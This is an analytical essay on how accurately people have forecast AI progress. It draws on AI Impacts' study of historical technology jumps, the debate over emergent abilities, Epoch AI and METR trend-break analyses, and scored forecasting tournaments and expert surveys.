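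Lists of famous underestimates have the same flaw. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews names people who built their careers around AI when he thought it a bad bet, and who were right. To learn how far to trust such people, we would also need the names of those who built their careers around other technologies with equal conviction and were wrong. Similarly, anyone who starts from the mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026 will find forecasts that were too low. If nobody resolves P versus NP before 2028, the market forecast that put the chance above 50% will be an example of one that was too high.

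A fairer test uses complete sets of predictions recorded in advance. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review run by an investor, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the forecasts have no probabilities, and the record leaves out events it made no forecast about. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers a separate set of 34 resolved AI questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and reports no evidence of bias in either direction. With so few questions, only a large bias would have been visible.

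Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists forecasts that can show errors in both directions, because experts gave dates for a fixed set of tasks before anyone knew the results. These are some of the tasks.

| Task | Experts' date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
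| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not yet reached |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not yet reached |

The experts' predicted dates were four or five years too late for writing code and answering open-ended questions, and too early for video games and laundry. Some errors on physical tasks have grown since Asterisk made the comparison. In November 2026, Erdil was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

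## How often technologies jump, and whether AI progress has jumped

To tell whether forecasters underestimate the probability of jumps, we need to know how often jumps happen. The largest study of this is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts last updated substantially in 2020. To learn how likely AI is to advance abruptly, the group examined 38 technological trends (37 by another of its counts), from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

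### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures how many years early a new record arrived:

size of jump = (new record − last record) / past yearly gain − years since the last record

Suppose a technology had been gaining two units a year, then went from 600 units to 800 in the past five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

Many technologies grow by a constant factor instead. If D is the number of years the trend takes to double, then

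size of jump = D × log₂(new value / value on the trend)

If a quantity doubles every 20 years, a step to eight times the trend value is three doublings, or a 60-year jump.

The researchers counted only jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump *robust* if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

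| Event | What improved | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
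| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature without electrical resistance | 140 |

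Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts five as robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The other 48 were at least 10 years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too patchy to be confident that these jumps were remarkable.

### The telegraph and the aeroplane

Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts used for its comparison, would take about four hours. A ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so a researcher tracking long documents would have found no jump in 1858.

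The figure of 2,085 years is so large partly because ships had improved so slowly. Dividing a big gain by a tiny yearly rate gives a huge number of years, here far more than the 366 between Columbus's first voyage and the cable. The figure shows that the telegraph broke completely with the old trend, but it doesn't mean people would otherwise have waited two thousand years for fast messages.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Ocean liners had been getting slowly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in around 16 hours, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Planes had gained speed gradually too. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached only in 1909, but it could not cross the ocean. If it could have, it would have been about six years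 ahead of the ships, too small a jump for AI Impacts to count.

No plane could compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes had been getting faster for 16 years, so the record rose by all of that improvement at once. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming, but someone who followed only the record would have had no warning. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile. It has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to succeed was bound to be far faster than any plane.

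### What the large jumps had in common

Several of the large jumps involved a threshold of this kind. A nuclear bomb, for example, needs a critical mass of material before a chain reaction can start. Nuclear weapons also relied on a newly discovered physical process. The superconductor of 1987 belonged to a class of materials that physicists had not expected to superconduct. Accepted theory appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but the new material was superconducting at over 90.

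Other jumps happened because someone built something extreme that few people wanted. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record AI Impacts could find was about one mile. The gun's shells carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city, so other armies may have been able to build one earlier but seen no reason to.

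Jumps were most common in product features that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Trends in those features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. This gives some support to Christiano's argument that competition leaves few huge improvements for one team to find. AI companies compete hard on the best-known benchmarks, so we might expect fewer jumps there than on measures nobody has been trying to improve.

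Famous inventions often produced no clear jump. AI Impacts found none in syphilis deaths after penicillin, and the printing press seems to have changed the growth rate of book production more than it caused a jump. The two AI trends in the study were also fairly smooth. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in recognising images. Chess programs improved steadily, except for one record in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend.

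### Why the study gives only an upper limit

Grace reports that 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. Yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend, so a forecaster who ignores them will usually be right about the next year but may miss a good part of the total change.

These rates don't apply to a trend picked at random, because the researchers looked for inventions that might have caused jumps and then chose measures that might show them. Whether an invention counts as a jump depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a 7,000-year jump in energy per weight, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Four of the ten events in the table come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. AI Impacts therefore treats its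 rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

The size of a jump depends as much on the assumed shape of the trend as on the measure. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early compared with a straight line or a constant growth rate. But the size of British warships had been growing along a *hyperbola*, a curve that approaches infinity at a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early compared with that curve.

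Gaps in old data can also make several small improvements look like one large step, as when historians know of only one record per century. Two cotton gins from the eighteenth century appear as jumps of over a thousand years each, perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines in between. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history. Grace expects more work to change many details but to add or remove no more than three of the ten large cases.

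The study is also hard to apply to AI because a jump of a given number of years requires a larger improvement when progress is fast. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every seven months. Ten years of progress is then about 17 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 144,000. A ten-year jump would mean going straight from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. AI could surprise forecasters badly without coming near the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts used, so it makes sense to look for AI jumps of months or a few years.

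### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about jumps in AI concerns the size of models rather than dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got almost no arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers right, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

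Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule usually creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large set of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how much of each answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

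If a correct answer takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right independently with probability p, then the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets half the steps right will usually score zero. If several models in a row score zero, the past yearly gain is also zero. AI Impacts' formula divides by that gain, so the first success counts as an infinitely large jump.

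Wei replied that the strict score is often the one we care about, because a wrong sum is useless even if most of its digits are right. Forecasting questions usually work the same way. A question about whether an AI system will solve a problem doesn't resolve at 90% if the system gets nine out of ten steps right. The smooth measure underlying the strict score is useful to forecasters only if someone publishes it before the strict score rises sharply.

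Later work partly supported both sides, finding that the scoring rule explains many of the sharp curves but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, and then they improved, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and another group found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model puts on each wrong option as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options follow no simple trend.

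Even if an ability depends on a real threshold in model size, it may develop gradually. Globaia, a group that publishes charts of AI trends, estimates that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If an ability goes from absent to reliable as computation grows tenfold, the change takes about 17 months at this rate. But if a company trains its next model with ten times the computation, the whole change will happen in a single release.

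### Looking for breaks in the trend

Researchers now test for jumps with two broad measures of AI capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.

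Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025 and compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break. The two lines fitted better, with a break in April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. But the 90% range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. By one standard measure, the data favoured a break by a factor of 5.7, so someone who had put the chance of a break at 50% should have raised it to about 85%.

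A trend drawn as two connected lines can show a change of pace but not a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for both by fitting separate lines to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to other models. The researchers fitted each of eight candidate curves to early data, checked how well it predicted the next models, then added a data point and repeated the test. Separate lines did best on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined score on mathematics tests. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

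A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on that kind of work. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models intensively. These measures overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. Some smoothly accelerating curves also predicted later models' results about as well as the separate lines did, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than suddenly.

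In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and other models 6. The trend line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them. The line for other models was then at 132.6, so the jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

That estimate relies on models that came out later. We can also apply AI Impacts' formula to o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, which beat the record from twelve weeks earlier by 6.6 points. The result depends on which earlier rate of progress we use.

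| Past rate | Where the rate comes from | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points a year | The records from March 2023 to June 2024 | 2 years |
| 6.4 points a year | Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models | 10 months |
| 8.3 points a year | Epoch AI's longer data, before April 2024 | 7 months |

A forecaster in the summer of 2024 who looked only at recent records would have seen slow progress and then a two-year jump. With more data, the same jump is less than a year. The 90% range for the next record on the old trend went up to nearly 138, and o1-mini's score was inside it. No record clearly left the range until December 2024, when the full version of o1 scored 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139.

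### Noise in the time horizons

Time horizons show a similar pattern, though less precisely. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that steady exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees two trends in the later data, with a doubling time of about seven months before 2024 and about three and a half months since. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the speed-up at only 40%, starting in October 2024.

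Measurements of the strongest models are too rough to reveal a modest jump. METR's 95% range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The top of the range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double about every four months, the range covers about 15 months of progress, so a jump equal to half a year of progress would be undetectable.

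The best models can now do nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tried to work around this problem for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. From Anthropic's own benchmark index, he estimated that the model could complete tasks of about six hours with an 80% success rate. That would be six months of progress in two months, a jump of four months. He estimated that it could complete tasks of about 40 hours, longer than any in METR's set, with a 50% success rate.

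### A jump or a change of slope

A jump puts progress ahead of the old trend once, and the lead then stays the same. A lasting change of slope creates a lead that keeps growing. If J is the size of a jump in years and progress afterwards runs at r times its old speed, then t years later the lead over the old trend is

lead = J + (r − 1) × t

On Epoch AI's figures for reasoning models, the jump (J) was worth about 0.7 years of progress at the old rate, and progress afterward was about 2.2 times as fast as before (r). After roughly seven months, the faster rate had added as much to the best score as the jump had. By June 2026 the best score was about 18 points above the old trend line, which is nearly three years of progress at the old rate. About a quarter of that lead came from the jump and the rest from the faster rate.

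So if a forecaster had extended the old line in August 2024, the forecast would have been far too low by 2026, mostly because the slope changed. A forecaster who missed the jump but measured the new slope in 2025 would have done well from then on. This fits the view that forecasters misjudge speed, though even careful measurement of the slope before September 2024 would not have revealed the slope after it.

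Grace found a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also raise the forecast for the years that follow. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Egyptian pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

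AI progress may have sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which led Lifland and colleagues to move their dates earlier. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

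The lower figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth for AI as a whole. Or earlier models from other companies may have been better tuned to these benchmarks, which would make their later progress look slower than it was. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

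It is also too early to say whether this is a one-time jump or a lasting change in the pace of progress. A single large training run could have raised the scores once, or AI may be speeding up the research that produces better AI, so that each gain brings the next one sooner. With only a year of data, the two look much the same, but their consequences differ greatly. Globaia calculates from the AI Futures Project's model that 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress if the pace holds at twice the old rate, and four to five years' worth if AI progress keeps accelerating itself.

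The newest record also doesn't settle whether AI progress has jumped. Epoch AI's September trend projected a best score of about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174. But the new score and the old range aren't on quite the same scale, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-4's score, for example, was 126 in the September data and 122 in November.

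### One capability or a broad index

Single capabilities can jump while a broad index hardly moves. If an index were a plain average of fifty benchmarks, a 40-point leap on one would raise it by less than a point. Epoch AI's index is not a plain average, but it dampens a leap on one test in a similar way. Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark in 2022 equaled about three years of expected progress. The largest jump on Epoch AI's index equaled about two years, even measured against the slow rate of 2023 and early 2024.

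A broad measure can be less smooth than the narrower ones it combines. Planes and ships each improved steadily, and only the combined record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when planes began making the trip. Something similar could happen in AI if a method that had been improving unnoticed overtook the standard one. Forecasters should therefore track methods that are behind but improving faster, as well as the record itself.

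Most forecasting questions concern a single capability, such as a score on one test or the solution of one problem, so a smooth index is weak evidence against a jump in that capability. The index's smooth rise also does not show whether the mathematics results of 2026 were jumps.

### How much probability a jump deserved

A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a jump of ten years or more on a broad measure of AI at less than 1% a year. Grace's rate of 0.1% covers only jumps that were both large and clear. AI Impacts found about six times as many when it included smaller and less certain ones, which would make the rate roughly 0.6%. It picked trends that looked likely to jump, so the rate for trends in general is probably lower.

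Smaller breaks deserved a much higher probability than larger ones. Between March 2023 and September 2026, Epoch AI's index had one fairly clear break, with a jump equal to about nine months of progress and a lasting change of slope. One break in three and a half years is a rate of about 29% a year. Because that rate rests on a single case, the true rate could easily be half or a third of it, and a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had no such break to count. Any probability from 10% to 30% a year seems defensible.

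Forecasters should have given a similar probability to a jump of several years on a new benchmark with little history. The questions Steinhardt commissioned are useful evidence because he chose the benchmarks before anyone knew the results. They produced six yearly results, four in the first year and two in the second, and one of these, Minerva's, was a clear jump. That suggests a rate of about 17%, again with a wide margin of error.

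A break becomes much more likely over longer periods. If a break has a 20% chance each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A forecaster who measured the current slope perfectly but drew a narrow range around it for the next three years would have been overconfident, because the slope would have changed about half the time.

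## What tournaments and surveys show about AI forecasts

Since 2022, several organisations have asked known groups of people for numerical forecasts about AI and scored them when the results came in. These records cover only a few years, but unlike lists of famous predictions, they include the forecasts that turned out well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Three of the AI questions asked for the best scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability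 each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures make most sense as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. On that reading a calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, because results would land in the upper half of the forecast as often as in the lower half. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance that a calibrated forecaster's figures would average a or less (for a up to 25%) is

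(4a)⁴ / 24

This comes to about one in 1,000 for the superforecasters and one in 25 for the experts. If a single advance produced all four outcomes, the chances are 9.7% and 24.6%. The true chances are somewhere in between. So the tournament is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little of AI, but weak evidence that the experts did.

The superforecasters were no less accurate than the experts overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts did better on AI, but their worse forecasts on climate technology offset that advantage. Their median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the real figure.

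Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the past trend, over all 38 questions. On the four AI outcomes, however, they did better than a no-change forecast would have, because they expected some progress, though less than occurred. The MATH benchmark was still new, so there was little past data from which to extrapolate a trend.

Participants also forecast how fast spending on the largest AI training runs would grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, while 34% multiplies it by 4.3 and 91% by about 25. Anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally underestimate the resulting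 models. The error concerns a steady trend, as the misjudged-speed view implies, but forecasting 6% growth is also close to forecasting no change.

The organisers had hoped that participants would persuade one another, and participants had incentives to share their best arguments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so it didn't favour either side.

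### The survey for 2025

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed had a very different outlook. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

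We can measure how far these people leaned toward the status quo by asking how much of the real change they expected:

share of change expected = (forecast − starting value) / (result − starting value)

A no-change forecast scores 0% and a perfect forecast 100%.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
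| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

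On the five benchmarks the shares average almost exactly 100%, though only because the overshoot on software bugs offsets the shortfalls on hacking and computer tasks. The median forecast beat a no-change forecast on every question except public concern. (The OSWorld result is a rough one, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.)

The respondents' ranges were also well calibrated. Some respondents gave an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 81% of these intervals contained it, averaged over the five benchmarks. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so the several hundred intervals amount to only five tests.

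Respondents also reacted to a jump that happened while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI's own analyst overestimated by more, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. Respondents raised their forecasts slightly too much after the news, whereas people who lean on the status quo would be expected to raise theirs too little.

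The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high for a related reason. Some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep middle of its S-curve, so they expected scores on this one to approach the ceiling by December.

Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applied to the correct starting figure, that growth gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

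The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, that would happen about 12% of the time, so the result isn't very surprising. The respondents' written reasons are more informative. On weapons, many argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and they were right as far as Epoch AI's analyst knew. But OpenAI's rule also covered meaningful help for people with basic training, and few respondents expected models to provide that.

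Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results over the next twelve months no more accurately than those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference.

### A panel that answers every month

The respondents in 2025 had chosen to take part, and many followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel is broader. It surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the general public, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

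Experts in one survey underestimated how quickly AI would improve on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In the survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

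However, that benchmark's hard set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. Each of the top four models had solved one when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The panel also disagreed a great deal, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

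The panel's forecasts of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, give a clearer view of how people extend a trend. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, with 255 days to go. Each median therefore implies a doubling time:

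doubling time = 255 days / log₂(forecast / 1.5)

| Group | Median forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| General public | 3.0 hours | 255 days |

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time at about 210 days and the doubling time during 2025 at about 135 days. The experts and superforecasters were in effect predicting a return to the long-run trend. At the 2025 rate, the record would have reached about 5.5 hours by the end of the year.

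On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That one model accounted for most of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. The panel seems to have misjudged the speed of progress, since its numbers match a real but outdated trend, though a record that doubles with a single release also looks somewhat like a jump.

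METR published newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure is for a 50% success rate and the panel's question was about an 80% rate, so the two can't be compared directly. But if the task length at 80% success also doubled every 3.6 months after May, it passed eight hours around October 2026. The median superforecaster expected that in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

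People who work on these measurements made similar errors about the 50% horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025 and now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

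Others guessed lower or about the same. In February, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a small play-money market, gave a 53% chance of more than 20 hours and a 14% chance of more than 40. In a rough poll of ten or so METR staff, which a trader quoted in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, the average estimate was a 29% chance of more than 32 hours. If a working week means about 40 hours, the result was near the top of all three forecasts. None of them gave it a chance close to zero, and calibrated forecasters should see results like this fairly often.

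Forecasts of time horizons have also been too high. In early 2025 ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, the best model that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. So an aggressive forecast for mid-2025 would have been far too high, while a moderate forecast of the same measure for 2026 would have been too low.

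The panel has also forecast when AI systems will outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates panelists expected: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

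Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* cites contests on Metaculus in which professional forecasters have led AI systems "by a large margin". The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that fresh human forecasts make a better comparison. Matching human forecasters also falls short of beating them, so these dates may still prove about right.

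### Superforecasters who now expect more

In 2022 superforecasters expected less of AI than domain experts did, but on the panel's question about eight-hour tasks they expected more. The institute also asked panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20.

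This counts against the idea that training in geopolitics permanently makes people too cautious about AI. Superforecasters seem to have noticed that their forecasts were too low and raised them, although the 2022 and 2026 groups were not the same people. But in the December 2025 survey, where superforecasters and experts disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress.

Both groups remain far more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the people who run AI companies. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a strong professional at nearly all non-manual paid work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody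 can score these dates yet, and they depend on when a panel will agree as well as when the technology will arrive.

### The biosecurity study

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts by 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on problems in laboratory work. Most of the experts thought this would not happen until 2030, but AI systems did it in early 2025.

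An error of about five years about public safety is serious, whatever caused it. The experts judged that recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely, so a government that relied on the dates they forecast would have started preparing late.

The kind of error is harder to identify. AI reached the threshold so close to the time of the study that many experts were probably wrong about what existing models could do, as well as how fast future ones would improve. Someone with an outdated view of current models will forecast too low even if they predict the rate of improvement correctly. The respondents to the AI Digest survey who doubted that models could help novices in biology may have made the same mistake.

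### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed people who publish at major AI conferences. The first survey was published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the latest as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table shows the dates by which the group as a whole gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening.

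| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

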